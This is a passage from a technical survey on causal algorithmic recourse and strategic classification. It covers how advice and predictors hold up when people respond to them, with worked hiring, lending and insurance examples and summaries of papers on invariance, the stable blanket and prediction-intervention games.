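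Causal recourse also looks for the easiest route to acceptance, but it accounts for the effects of features on one another. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates this with a bank that lends only if income exceeds spending by at least 1. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so raising her income by 0.5 looks sufficient. But if people spend a fraction α of any extra income, she needs a raise of 0.5/(1 − α). That is 1 when α is 0.5, and no raise is enough when α is 1 or more. Causal recourse accounts for this extra spending, but it would still recommend that the rejected engineer publish trivial code if that were easier than practising, because its goal is to change the prediction.

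Improvement-focused causal recourse, which König and colleagues introduced in 2022, targets the outcome instead of the prediction. It recommends the least demanding action that makes a good outcome likely enough. For the rejected engineer, one more unit of practice raises her expected skill to 0, which gives her an even chance of reaching the standard. A 90 percent chance would take about 1.9 units. Her contributions rise along with her skill, so the existing predictor detects the change. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid. Advice aimed at the prediction may be to take cough drops, which hide a symptom, while advice aimed at the outcome is to get vaccinated.

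They compared the methods on simulated and partly simulated data. In a test about programmers, both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to the applicant's GitHub profile, such as adding commits, and almost nobody who followed this advice became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or work experience. Its advice took much more effort to follow, so an applicant who needs a job soon might reasonably prefer to add commits. Across the experiments, it averaged about 4.2 on the measure of effort, against 1.3 to 1.8 for the other methods.

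Advice about improvement also doesn't help someone who thinks the decision was wrong. König and colleagues mention a person whose predicted Covid risk is high because of a spurious association with her country of origin. She needs to know what the predictor used, so they suggest giving such people additional explanations that let them contest the decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, go further and argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead of recourse. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) points out that the decision-maker can benefit from advice that raises people's true qualifications, but that every recommendation also reveals something about the decision rule.

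### Whether the advice survives retraining

An applicant who spends a year following advice wants it to work when she reapplies, but by then the employer may have retrained its predictor on people who followed the same advice. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) illustrates this problem with an example from car insurance. If defensive drivers tend to own minivans, an insurer may use minivan ownership to predict risk and charge owners less. Once enough drivers who aren't defensive buy minivans to get the lower premium, owning one no longer predicts defensive driving, and an insurer that refits its predictor stops offering the discount.

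König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, work out when this happens. They call advice performatively valid if the best retrained predictor still accepts everyone whom the original would have accepted, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed advice. A sufficient condition is that, once we know a person's new features, learning that she acted on advice tells us nothing more about her outcome. Using d-separation, they prove that without hidden confounders only two things can violate this condition:

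- the advice is to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity;
- the decision or the advice depends on an effect of the outcome, even if the advice is to change only causes.

By following the padding advice, the rejected engineer would change an effect. König and colleagues analyse a model with the same equations, in which a psychiatric patient asks to spend a day outside and can change her answers in a quick mood examination. Patients who follow such advice land exactly on the old decision boundary. After retraining, the predictor relies more on the patient's general risk score and again rejects those with an unfavourable score.

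Dependence on effects is a subtler problem, because the advice can be good and still fail. In another of their examples, half the applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has an unobserved level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with a degree are qualified if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub. Among people without one, all the qualified and none of the unqualified are active. The employer accepts anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be qualified. She therefore accepts everyone with a degree, since 55 percent of them are qualified, and rejects only people who have no degree and are not active on GitHub.

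She advises the rejected applicants to get a degree. None of them were qualified before, and they all have autonomy below 0.55, so the degree makes about 18 percent of them qualified, which is a real improvement. But when they make up a fifth of the applicants with degrees, the qualified share of that group drops to about 48 percent, and the retrained predictor rejects everyone in it, including people who already had a degree.

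König and colleagues also prove that advice to change only causes stays valid if either of two further assumptions holds. The first is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and on its effects are redrawn before the person reapplies. The second is that these influences stay the same but combine in a suitably simple way, as in linear models with additive noise. The hiring model is of this kind, so an employer can safely advise people to practise, even though her predictor uses contributions.

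In the experiments, improvement-focused advice kept its acceptance rate after retraining in every setting, while counterfactual explanations and causal recourse did much worse. Acceptance after retraining fell by nearly 80 percent for both in a test on college grades. These results should be discounted somewhat, because the costs assigned to actions made changing effects more attractive than changing causes, and the college test simulated students from a linear model fitted to real data, using an assumed causal graph. The theorem already guarantees that advice about causes stays valid for such a model, so the test mainly shows how badly the other methods can fail.

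Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, choose the predictor and the advice together, looking for a predictor that retraining would leave unchanged. The recommended action again depends on the inverse of a cost matrix, now multiplied by a matrix of the features' effects on one another. When they made downstream features easy to change, the advice shifted towards those features. On partly simulated loan data, repeated retraining did not converge when people responded strongly, though small gradient steps worked better. On data about 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, repeated retraining converged at every response strength they tried. No client received advice, and the method takes the causal graph as given.

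All of this work needs some assumption about what stays the same between two applications. Miller and colleagues hold a person's noise values fixed when they compute her new outcome. Plečko and colleagues object that a student who retakes an exam has the same ability but not the same sleep or stress. In the hiring model, an applicant with average practice and contributions of −2 has an expected skill of −1, all of it due to the noise U_Y. If that noise is a lasting lack of talent, she needs a unit of practice to reach the average. If it was a bad month, her expected skill returns to 0 even without advice, and an employer who compares her skill before and after advising her would wrongly credit the advice. This matters more for recourse than for I(f), because I(f) averages over everyone, while recourse goes only to people who were rejected and so had worse luck than most. Plečko and colleagues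 therefore develop methods that use records of the same people before and after they act to learn how much of a person's noise carries over.

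## Which features stay predictive after people intervene

An employer needs her predictor to stay accurate once applicants respond to it, even if she gives them no advice. A predictor based on the causes of skill stays accurate under two assumptions, and it can also include some effects of skill without losing that accuracy.

### The outcome given its causes

In the hiring model, the relation between practice and skill stays the same when applicants change how much they practise or how much code they publish, because neither change alters the equation for skill, Y := X + U_Y. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove that in linear models with any number of variables, the outcome keeps the same distribution given all its parents, however people intervene on the other variables.

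The argument assumes that nobody intervenes on the equation for skill, as a new teaching method would. It also assumes that U_Y is independent of practice, both before and after people respond, so practice and skill can't have a hidden confounder. Suppose less talented applicants practise more to compensate, and each applicant changes her practice by −U_Y. Average skill among people with practice x then changes from x to x/2, even though the equation for skill hasn't changed.

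Peters and colleagues warn that a predictor can also stop being valid after an intervention if it leaves out a direct cause or replaces it with an indirect one. If time with a mentor also builds skill, and people who practise a lot tend to have mentors, then the relation between practice and skill partly reflects the effect of mentoring. That relation changes when a mentoring scheme closes.

Whether real mechanisms stay fixed in this way is an empirical question. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) appeals to the intuition that a causal mechanism is a property of the physical world and doesn't depend on its inputs. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of gene splicing, whose basic machinery may be the same in species with different genomes.

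Predicting a cause from its effect is less stable. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of handwriting recognition, where the digit a person means to write causes the image. If people start writing more sevens but form each digit as before, a stroke that could be a one or a seven is now more likely to be a seven, so the best guess for the same image can change.

### Covariate shift

The distribution of a causal feature can also change when people respond to a predictor. For example, more applicants may practice a lot, while the distribution of skill at each level of practice stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

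In the hiring model, covariate shift does not change the error of a predictor based on practice, which always equals the variance of U_Y. In other models the error can change. Suppose borrowers with a steady job default with probability 1/3 and other borrowers with probability 1/2, and a bank predicts these probabilities. For a group with default probability p, the mean squared error is p(1 − p), which is 2/9 for borrowers with steady jobs and 1/4 for the others. If some borrowers leave steady jobs and the two probabilities stay the same, the bank's overall error rises, but no other predictor based on employment would have a lower error.

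A fitted predictor can also be wrong about the relation between features and outcome. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that learning from limited data may favour a simple function that fits well where most of the data were. If people's features move away from that range, the decision-maker may have to refit the predictor even though the true relation hasn't changed.

### Effects that are safe to use

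A set of features is invariant if the outcome's distribution given those features is the same in every environment, meaning every setting or period with its own interventions. The outcome's causes form one such set. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that adding features the outcome doesn't affect keeps this set invariant. But these features add no information about the outcome once its causes are known, so a predictor that improves on one using only the causes has to include at least one of the outcome's effects.

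*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives an example about skin cancer. A model trained on one group of patients has to work on another group with different skin tones. One symptom depends on skin tone, so its relation to the disease differs between the groups. If another symptom arises in the same way in both groups, it forms an invariant set with the causes of the disease, and this set may predict better than the causes alone.

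The employer could also add a supervised test, W := Y + U_W, where U_W is independent noise with variance 1 and nobody can fake the result. The best guess from practice and the test is (X + W)/2, with an error of 1/2. Adding public code Z changes the best guess to (X + W + Z)/3 and reduces the error to 1/3. If everyone then adds d units of trivial code, this guess rises by d/3 and its error becomes 1/3 + d²/9. When d is above about 1.22, the error exceeds 1/2 and the employer would do better without public code.

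| Response | X | W | X and W | X, W and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Everyone adds 2 units of code | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Everyone practises 2 units more | 1 | 1.11 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Everyone fakes 2 points on the test | 1 | 2.44 | 1.5 | 0.78 |

The last row shows how much depends on the test being secure. The third row shows that the test is safe only in combination with practice, because on its own it underestimates a general gain in skill, as public code alone did.

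A graph can show why if it includes a variable E for people's responses, with an arrow from E to everything they can change, here X and Z. A set of features is invariant if it blocks every path from E to Y. There are two such paths, and the test is on neither. Including practice (X) blocks the first, E → X → Y. The second, E → Z ← Y, has a collider at Z, so it stays blocked as long as the predictor uses neither Z nor anything downstream of Z.

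An employer who isn't sure whether applicants can fake the test can check it on a few new applicants once she learns their skill. For linear predictors, with n new cases and k candidate feature sets, Kostin and colleagues show how to match the best candidate if its error is lower than the others' by at least about log(k)/n, provided the old dataset is large and the mix of cases hasn't changed too much. When the gap is much smaller than that, no method can reliably pick the better one. In the hiring example, the errors from using practice alone and using practice with a secure test differ by 1/2, so fairly few new cases should be enough.

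### The prediction-intervention game

In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) study how to choose a predictor when people will respond to it but the decision-maker doesn't know exactly how. The decision-maker, called the leader, publishes a predictor. The follower sees it and intervenes on some of the features for his own ends. The leader knows which features the follower can change and, in the main results, also knows the causal graph.

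In their example, a car insurer predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only safety features affect them. A customer getting quotes online may discover that another colour brings a lower premium. Choosing that colour lowers his predicted risk but not his true risk, while installing safety features lowers both.

R_e(f) is the error of predictor f in environment e, and V_e(f) is the follower's gain there. The follower picks an environment that maximises V_e(f), and the leader wants the f with the lowest error in that environment. If several environments are equally good for him, she counts the one with the highest error. He can set a feature to a constant, shift it, randomise it, or make it depend on other features, but he can't change the equation for the outcome. A single follower can represent a whole population, because many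 individuals who each respond to their own circumstances have the same combined effect as one follower.

In Miller and colleagues' model, described in the previous section, a predictor's effect depended on a cost matrix that an employer would rarely know. Kühne and colleagues' guarantees don't require the employer to know people's costs.

Kühne and colleagues also describe a real case from American credit scoring. A person can be an authorised user of someone else's credit card without being liable for the debt, and scoring models traditionally treated such accounts like the person's own. Companies began charging people, typically $1,000 to $2,000, to be added to strangers' well-kept accounts. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate by Brevoort and colleagues that one added account moves 28 percent of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category. In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced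 that its next model would ignore these accounts. But lenders must consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, and credit records don't show which authorised users are spouses. After warnings that ignoring the accounts might be illegal, FICO reduced their weight instead. Dropping them would have made no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy, but would have made predictions significantly worse for people with at most two accounts of their own.

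### Reading the stable blanket off a graph

The feature set that Kühne and colleagues recommend is the stable blanket, which Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*. Given a causal graph without hidden confounders, the leader can find it in three steps:

1. Find the children of the outcome that people can change directly.
2. Cross out these children and everything downstream of them.
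3. Keep the parents of the outcome, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children.

In the hiring model with the test, she crosses out public code and keeps practice and the test. If a recruiter's rating depends partly on public code, she also crosses out the rating, even though applicants can't change it directly.

The "other parents" in step 3 can improve the prediction even if they have no relation to the outcome on their own. Suppose the test comes in easier and harder versions, so that W := Y + D + U_W, where D is how easy the version is and has variance 1. D contains no information about skill, but it helps the employer interpret the score. Her error is 2/3 when she uses only practice and the score, and 1/2 when she adds D. Including D also protects her if applicants can choose their version. Someone who picks a version one point easier scores one point higher, and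 the predictor subtracts that point.

If people can't change anything, the stable blanket is the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. If people can change everything except the outcome, the stable blanket shrinks to the outcome's parents, which are its direct causes. Pfister and colleagues prove that between these extremes, the stable blanket has the lowest average error of any invariant set.

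Their toy example uses the three equations of the hiring model, with a shift in the last one that differs between environments. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives the manipulated feature a weight of 1/(2 + v), where v is the variance of the shift, which is the same formula as for retraining after uneven padding. So if the shifts in the training data are very large, regression nearly ignores the feature, even without using a graph. But a predictor trained on mild manipulation still relies on the feature and can make large errors when people manipulate it more.

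Responses may also create new arrows. For instance, applicants might look at their test scores before deciding how much code to publish. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket stays the same as long as the new arrows don't start from the outcome or a crossed-out feature and don't create a cycle. They consider these conditions realistic for people who make their changes before applying. The conditions are less realistic for people who change one feature, watch how the system reacts, and then change another.

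### Comparison with the causes alone

Among predictors that avoid the crossed-out features, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest error in every environment. Kühne and colleagues prove this for squared error and for other losses that the true average minimises. Given the stable blanket, the other permitted features add no information about the outcome, and the relation between the blanket and the outcome is the same in every environment. The causes are among the permitted features, so a predictor based on them can't have a lower error than the stable blanket's in any environment.

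People may respond differently to the two predictors, so this doesn't show which one does better in the game. The stable blanket is still provably at least as good as the causes for two kinds of follower. One is an adversary who tries to make the leader's error as large as possible. The other wants a high or low average prediction and faces a penalty for making changes, which is the same whichever predictor the leader uses.

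The proof for this second follower uses the fact that, with an invariant set, the average prediction equals the average outcome in every environment. Both predictors therefore give the same average in any environment the follower might pick, so he makes the same choice under both. In the environment he chooses, the stable blanket's error is no higher than the other predictor's.

It also follows that a person can't raise the average prediction without raising the average outcome. In the previous section's mentoring example, rewarding practice alone led applicants to give up time with a mentor, and their skill fell by 2. If the predictor used both causes with their true weights, its prediction would also fall by 2, so nobody would gain from that trade.

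For other followers the order can reverse, and the predictor based on causes can have a lower error than the one based on the stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which the follower sets a cause to one of two values, giving the outcome probability 1/2 or 1/3. The stable blanket contains an additional feature that fully reveals the outcome in the 1/3 setting and contains no information in the 1/2 setting. The follower wants the average squared prediction to be small. If the leader uses the predictor based on the cause, the follower picks the 1/3 setting, and the leader's error is 2/9. If the leader uses the predictor that includes the additional feature, the follower picks the 1/2 setting, and the error is 1/4.

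That objective is artificial, but the theorem also doesn't cover a more common case, in which someone gains a fixed amount for passing a threshold and so doesn't care about the average prediction. Such reversals can't happen in the hiring model, because predicting from practice alone always gives an error of 1 and adding the test always reduces it to 1/2. The same holds in any linear model with normal noise, where the error of an invariant predictor is constant.

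### When a crossed-out feature would have helped

Some predictors that use manipulated features can do better than the ones compared so far, which don't use any. If every applicant adds one unit of code and can't add more, the predictor that uses X, W and Z has an error of 0.44, compared with 0.5 without Z.

Kühne and colleagues give conditions under which no predictor of any kind has a lower worst-case error than the stable blanket. One sufficient condition is that people can replace every child of the outcome that they control with pure noise, and no child outside their control is downstream of one they control. Kühne and colleagues think this is plausible for a health outcome whose effects are separate sensor readings and questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. The condition fails if people can change their features only by a limited amount.

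Even where it holds, the worst case may be one that nobody would choose. In another of their examples, one feature is the outcome plus a shift and noise, and a second feature is the shift plus separate noise. Taking the difference between the features cancels the shift and gives an error of 2/3. The stable blanket is empty here, so a leader who relied on it would have to guess the average, with an error of 1. If the follower replaced the first feature with noise, the error from using the difference would rise to 4/3. But a follower who wants a low prediction wouldn't do this, because it would raise his average prediction. The leader therefore does better in the game by using the gameable feature.

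Their main counterexample violates the requirement about downstream children. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and people can set a feature X₂ to 0 or 1 however they like, even based on the outcome. Another feature, X₁, always equals the outcome when X₂ = 0, but is wrong with probability p < 1/2 when X₂ = 1. This is like a pass-or-fail test that candidates can take either at a test centre, where the result is always right, or at home, where it is sometimes wrong.

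Step 2 removes X₂ because people control it, and X₁ because it is downstream. No features are left, so the predictor always outputs 1/2 and has an error of 1/4. A better rule is to trust the result from the test centre completely and the result from home with confidence 1 − p. Its error is at most p(1 − p) whatever people do, which is 0.09 when p = 0.1.

In the counterexample, a candidate's skill may affect where she takes the test, whereas in the earlier example it did not affect whether she took the easier or harder version. Her choice of place can then be informative about skill in one environment and uninformative in the next, so conditioning on it doesn't give an invariant prediction, even though the test works the same way throughout. For squared error, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph with an untouched child downstream of a manipulated one has some model in which the stable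 blanket isn't the best choice in the worst case. Every graph also has a model in which it is, so the leader can't always tell from the graph alone whether to use it.

### Simulated followers

Kühne and colleagues simulated a game with five features to see how large these effects can be. X₁ and X₂ cause the outcome, X₃ and X₄ are effects of it, and X₅ is downstream of X₄. The follower can shift X₁ and X₄, but nobody can alter X₃. No shift can exceed a bound b. The follower is a neural network trained either to maximise the leader's error or to minimise the prediction.

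In the linear version, the leader knows the exact regression functions, and the errors can be calculated from the equations. Whatever the follower does, the error is 0.16 using the causes and 0.083 using the stable blanket, which adds X₃. Using all five features gives an error of 0.016 before anyone responds, but if the follower shifts X₄ by a constant b, the error grows by about 0.33b². It exceeds the stable blanket's error at a shift of about 0.45 and the causes' error at about 0.66, and reaches roughly 0.35 at a shift of 1. The simulated curves had the same shape, with two flat lines and one that rose steeply.

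The nonlinear version used neural-network predictors trained on 50,000 cases. The stable blanket again predicted better than the causes at every bound, but the error of both rose slightly as the bound b increased. For the causes, the whole increase between b = 0.25 and b = 1 came from estimation error, since the follower could push people to places where the fitted function was wrong. For the stable blanket, about 80 percent of the increase was a real loss of information, because the follower moved the outcome to values at which X₃ is less informative. More training data made both increases smaller but did not stabilise the predictor that used all the features.

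The theorems already imply how the two invariant predictors rank, so the simulations mainly show how much using X₄ hurts prediction and how a follower can exploit errors in a fitted predictor.

### The light tunnel

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe a computer-controlled tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers, and light sensors at three positions. In one test, they predicted the first infrared reading using linear regressions on more and more variables. The model that used only the causes (the red, green and blue settings of the source) was the most stable across environments. Adding other variables reduced the error on the training distribution but increased it in environments where an intervention affected those variables.

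Kühne and colleagues used the tunnel to set up a game. The outcome is whether the first infrared reading exceeds 12,500. The features are the three colour settings and the infrared and visible-light readings at the second and third positions. After the outcome is known, the computer, acting as the follower, adjusts a small infrared lamp and a polariser, which affect only the readings at the third position. In the training data, positive outcomes tended to occur with higher infrared readings at that position, but some of the settings available to the follower could reverse this pattern.

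The leader trained random forests on 10,000 cases from each of three environments. From up to 49 candidate environments, the follower then chose the one with the lowest average prediction across 500 measurements. The leader's error was calculated on another 500 measurements. Only the predictor that used every feature gave the follower much influence over the prediction, and it had the highest error when the follower could choose from many environments.

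The experiment also showed what can happen when the graph is wrong. Gamella and colleagues had published a partial graph of the tunnel and warned that a missing arrow doesn't rule out an effect or a hidden confounder. If missing arrows are nevertheless read as ruling these out, the graph implies that the sensors are independent of one another given the colour settings, so the stable blanket contains only the colours. Kühne and colleagues tested four of the implied independences in the pooled training data and rejected all of them, each with a p-value below 0.001. They suspect that a hidden confounder, such as background light, affects all the sensors.

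If so, the readings at the second position add information about the outcome beyond the colours, and the follower can't affect them. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the stable blanket to graphs like this one, and its method selects the colours and both readings at the second position. This larger set did have a lower error than the colours alone, and both errors stayed nearly constant under the follower's interventions, so the mistake in the graph reduced accuracy but not stability. With hidden variables, the graph may not determine the best set. Kühne and colleagues give an example with two candidate sets, one with an error of 3/4 and the other with an error of 1/(1 + a²), where a is the strength of one arrow. The second set is better when a = 2 and worse when a = 1/2, although the graph is the same in both cases.

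They also tried a method that uses no graph, called stabilised classification. It checks every subset of the seven features, keeps those whose relation to the outcome looks the same in all training environments, and averages the most predictive of these. Only the larger set passed both filters. Once the follower had five or more environments to choose from, the resulting predictor tied for the lowest error with a forest that was given that set directly. This result depended on having enough variation across the three training environments to expose the readings that the follower could manipulate, which a decision-maker can't count on in general.

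## What is lost and gained by using only causes

An employer who drops public code from her predictor accepts larger errors today to avoid errors that applicants' responses might cause later. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, distinguish these two kinds of error. A predictor has an incomplete-information error if its features leave out something relevant to the outcome. It has a transfer error if the relation it learned from old data no longer holds in the new data. In the hiring model, the incomplete-information error is the error that would remain if the employer refitted the same features to applicants who have already responded, and the transfer error is the rest.

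| Features | Response | Incomplete information | Transfer | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Any of those below | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Practice and code | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Practice and code | Everyone adds 2 units of code | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Practice and code | Added code varies, with variance 4 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

Uneven padding increases both kinds of error, but the incomplete-information error stays below the value of 1 that practice alone gives. The transfer error is therefore the only accuracy-related reason to drop code, and the employer can't tell from its old records how large that error will be. *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation* (2021) makes the more general point that nobody can work out the balance between the two errors from the old data alone. When Magliacane and colleagues simulated 200 random linear models, choosing features for their invariance helped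 more when the intervention was larger. It seemed to do worse than ordinary feature selection when the new data closely resembled the old.

### A hidden variable behind the outcome

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, by António Góis and colleagues, applies this split to people who respond to a predictor. In its graph, causes such as income have an arrow into the outcome, which is whether an applicant repays a loan. A non-causal feature such as education has no arrow into repayment, but a hidden variable U, such as socioeconomic status, influences both. Education therefore helps predict repayment even when the bank knows an applicant's income, but getting another certificate doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay. Public code has a similar role in the hiring model, where it adds information about hidden talent.

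The bank predicts a probability of repayment, and its loss for each applicant is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to what then happened. This is called cross-entropy. A forecast of 50 percent always has a loss of 1 bit, and the loss grows without limit as the bank becomes certain of something false. After people respond, the average loss is

incomplete-information error + transfer error + entropy

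The entropy is the loss that would remain even if the bank knew U as well as income. Some loss may remain because repayment may also depend on chance. The incomplete-information error is the extra loss of the best refitted predictor. The transfer error is the further loss from using the old predictor instead of the refitted one. None of the three can be negative.

The best predictor based on income alone has no transfer error. It equals the repayment rate at each income, averaged over U. Applicants who respond to it choose a new income based on their old one and not on U, so the average at each income stays the same.

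This argument holds only if income is independent of U, as it is in the graph. That is doubtful in the loan example, since people from well-off families often earn more. Suppose the chance of repayment is 40 percent, plus 30 points for a high income and 30 points for a well-off background. If 80 percent of high earners and 20 percent of low earners have such a background, the repayment rates in the bank's records are 94 percent for high earners and 46 percent for low earners. When low earners get a raise, they keep their backgrounds, so their rate rises to 76 percent, not 94. A predictor based only on a cause then has a transfer error too.

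Góis and colleagues prove that the transfer error has no upper limit for a predictor that also uses education. If the bank accepts anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 99 percent, applicants who change their features stop as soon as they reach 99 percent. If only 60 percent of them repay, the transfer error for this group is about 1.7 bits. If the bank requires 99.99 percent and still only 60 percent repay, the error is about 4.3 bits.

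The contrast is smaller in practice. A bank that keeps its forecasts between 1 and 99 percent can't lose more than 6.6 bits on anyone, and an error rate can't exceed 100 percent however people respond. The guarantee for causes is also modest. With a yes-or-no outcome, the best predictor based on causes loses at most 1 bit on average, and a bank could get the same guarantee by forecasting 50 percent for everyone.

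### A bar high enough to remove the error

Theorem 4.6 in the same paper gives conditions under which a rule based only on causes makes no errors after people respond. Here income and U fully determine repayment. Everybody repays at high incomes, and nobody does at low incomes. In the ambiguous region between them, U determines whether a person repays.

In the paper's worked example, income is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and half the applicants have U = 1, which we can read as a well-off background. An applicant repays if income + 0.5U is at least 0, so the ambiguous region runs from −0.5 to 0. Each applicant has a budget of 0.5 to spend on getting accepted, and raising her income by some amount costs her that amount. The bank accepts applicants with incomes of at least 0.

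- Applicants at 0 or above stay where they are, and all of them repay.
- Applicants between −0.5 and 0 raise their income to 0. The bank accepts them, and they repay whatever their background.
- Applicants below −0.5 can't afford to reach 0. The bank rejects them, correctly, because none of them would have repaid.

A larger budget only lets more of the poorest applicants reach 0, where they also repay, so the error stays at zero. The general proof follows the same three steps for any number of causes. It assumes that raising the causes never makes a good outcome less likely, and that anyone in the ambiguous region can, with limited effort, reach a point where U no longer matters.

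The example also includes education, which is spread between −1 and 1 for applicants with U = 0 and between 0 and 2 for those with U = 1. The most accurate linear rule on past data accepts applicants whose income plus 0.224 times their education is at least −0.138.

| Rule | Error before responses | Error after responses | Accepted after responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least 0 | 12.5% | 0% | 75% |
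| Income at least −0.5 | 12.5% | 25% | 100% |
| Income and education | 7.7% | 16.2% | 87% |

The two income rules use the same feature and do equally well on past data, as would a rule with any other bar between −0.5 and 0. Only one of the two reaches zero error. To choose it, the bank has to know where the ambiguous region ends, and it can't learn that from its past error rate.

The rule that uses education makes errors because it lets people stop at incomes where some of them still default. Everyone who responds to the rule raises her income rather than her education, since a unit of income adds more than four times as much to her score and takes the same effort. The example therefore supports setting a demanding threshold more than it supports dropping non-causal features.

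The theorem doesn't apply to budgets below 0.5. In this example, accepting incomes of at least 0 is still the best straight-line rule down to a budget of 1/3, where it misclassifies about 4 percent of applicants. Just below 1/3, the best rule uses education again.

These are strong assumptions. In the hiring model, talent is normally distributed, so no amount of practice guarantees skill. If the employer needs skill of at least 0 and gets everyone to practise to at least level 2, about 2 percent still fall short. The theorem also requires every borderline applicant to know the rule and be able to make the effort. Part of the success also comes from changing the population. In the loan example, with a budget of 1, every applicant reaches the bar and repays, so the bank has no one to reject.

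### Simulated budgets and costs

Góis and colleagues simulated a linear version with one cause, one non-causal feature and a hidden yes-or-no variable. Because people respond differently to each rule, the researchers searched a grid of possible weights for the rule that made the fewest errors after people responded. As the budget grew, the best weight on the non-causal feature fell to zero.

They also tuned rules for one budget and tested them with another. Once the training budget was large enough for people to cross the ambiguous region, the rule based on the cause kept zero error even when people exceeded it. Rules that used both features did worse in that case. This matters because a decision-maker can easily underestimate how much a loan or a job is worth to somebody.

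When the predictors were fitted to data from before anyone responded to them, which one did better depended on which feature was easier to change. The predictor that used the non-causal feature had a far higher loss when that feature was much easier to change than the cause. When the cause was much easier to change, the predictor restricted to causes did slightly worse, because people had little reason to game the non-causal feature and it left out the useful information in that feature.

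Another set of simulations took income and age from a real credit dataset and generated the hidden variable and the outcomes artificially. The patterns were the same, but this doesn't test whether the assumed graph is correct, because the outcomes were generated from it. Age is also an odd choice of gameable feature, since real applicants can't change their age. A bank could keep it in the predictor without causing a transfer error, for much the same reason that the stable blanket includes effects nobody can alter.

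### Two shifts in the data

*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies how a decision-maker can keep both causal and non-causal features and learn from people's responses. It starts from the different ways the two kinds change the data.

When people change a non-causal feature, their outcomes don't change. Suppose a bank requires a score of 5, and everyone with a score between 3 and 5 raises it to exactly 5 without becoming more likely to repay. The repayment rate at 5 is now an average over the whole group, and the bank can't use scores to tell its members apart, however much new data it collects. But if the bank knows how people respond, it can calculate this average from its old records.

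When people change a cause, their outcomes may change too. If the causes are independent of the hidden variable, this is covariate shift. The main difficulty then is that people may move to values for which the decision-maker has few past cases, and new data helps with this.

Their algorithm uses this difference:

1. Learn from old data to predict the outcome from all features, with the non-causal ones standing in for the hidden variable.
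2. For a candidate rule, work out how each person would respond. Predict her new outcome from her new causes and her old non-causal features, because padding doesn't change the hidden variable.
3. Choose the rule whose decisions best match these predicted outcomes.
4. Deploy it, collect data on people who have responded, estimate what their non-causal features were before, and repeat.

An optional term favours rules that lead people to values with few past cases, so that the decision-maker learns what happens there.

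Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested the algorithm on card fraud and spam data. They simulated the responses and generated outcomes from models fitted to the real labels. With the optional term, the algorithm's accuracy was 87.8 percent on card fraud and 92.7 percent on spam. A method that anticipated responses but treated outcomes as fixed reached 78.4 and 84.0 percent, and ordinary training reached 66.7 and 75.4 percent. On card fraud, the algorithm was also more accurate than ordinary training is when nobody responds (77.5 percent), because it led people to values where their outcomes were good and easier to predict.

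The paper's appendix also compares two simpler methods that retrain on all the data collected so far and differ only in whether they use every feature or just the causes. The table gives their accuracy in percent at four costs of changing features.

| Relative cost of change | Card fraud, all features | Card fraud, causes only | Spam, all features | Spam, causes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.6 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
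| 1 | 71.6 | 63.6 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| 2 | 73.6 | 64.9 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| 4 | 74.8 | 66.6 | 84.8 | 83.6 |

On spam, using only the causes worked better when changes were easy and worse when they were hard, as we would expect from the split into two errors. On card fraud, dropping the other features lowered performance by at least 8 points, however easy or hard changes were. Since the researchers chose which features were causes and simulated the responses, the table shows that using only causes can help or hurt, but not how often it does either.

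A decision-maker who isn't sure which features are causes may also lose more by dropping features than by misclassifying them. The accuracy of Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm fell slowly when they gave it the wrong type for some features, but quickly when they removed those features.

### What a stricter bar costs the people scored

So far we have judged rules mostly by the decision-maker's errors. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) considers the people a rule is meant to accept, those with good outcomes. It defines the rule's social burden as the average cost these people would have to bear to get accepted. In the paper's model, changing a person's features never changes their outcome.

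Suppose applicants' true chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and exaggerating their chances costs them 0.5 for every 0.1, so nobody will exaggerate by more than 0.2. If the bank sets its threshold at 0.5, everyone with a true chance of at least 0.3 gets a loan. If it raises the threshold to 0.7, exactly the people with a true chance of at least 0.5 get loans, but those between 0.5 and 0.7 have to exaggerate to get loans they deserved anyway.

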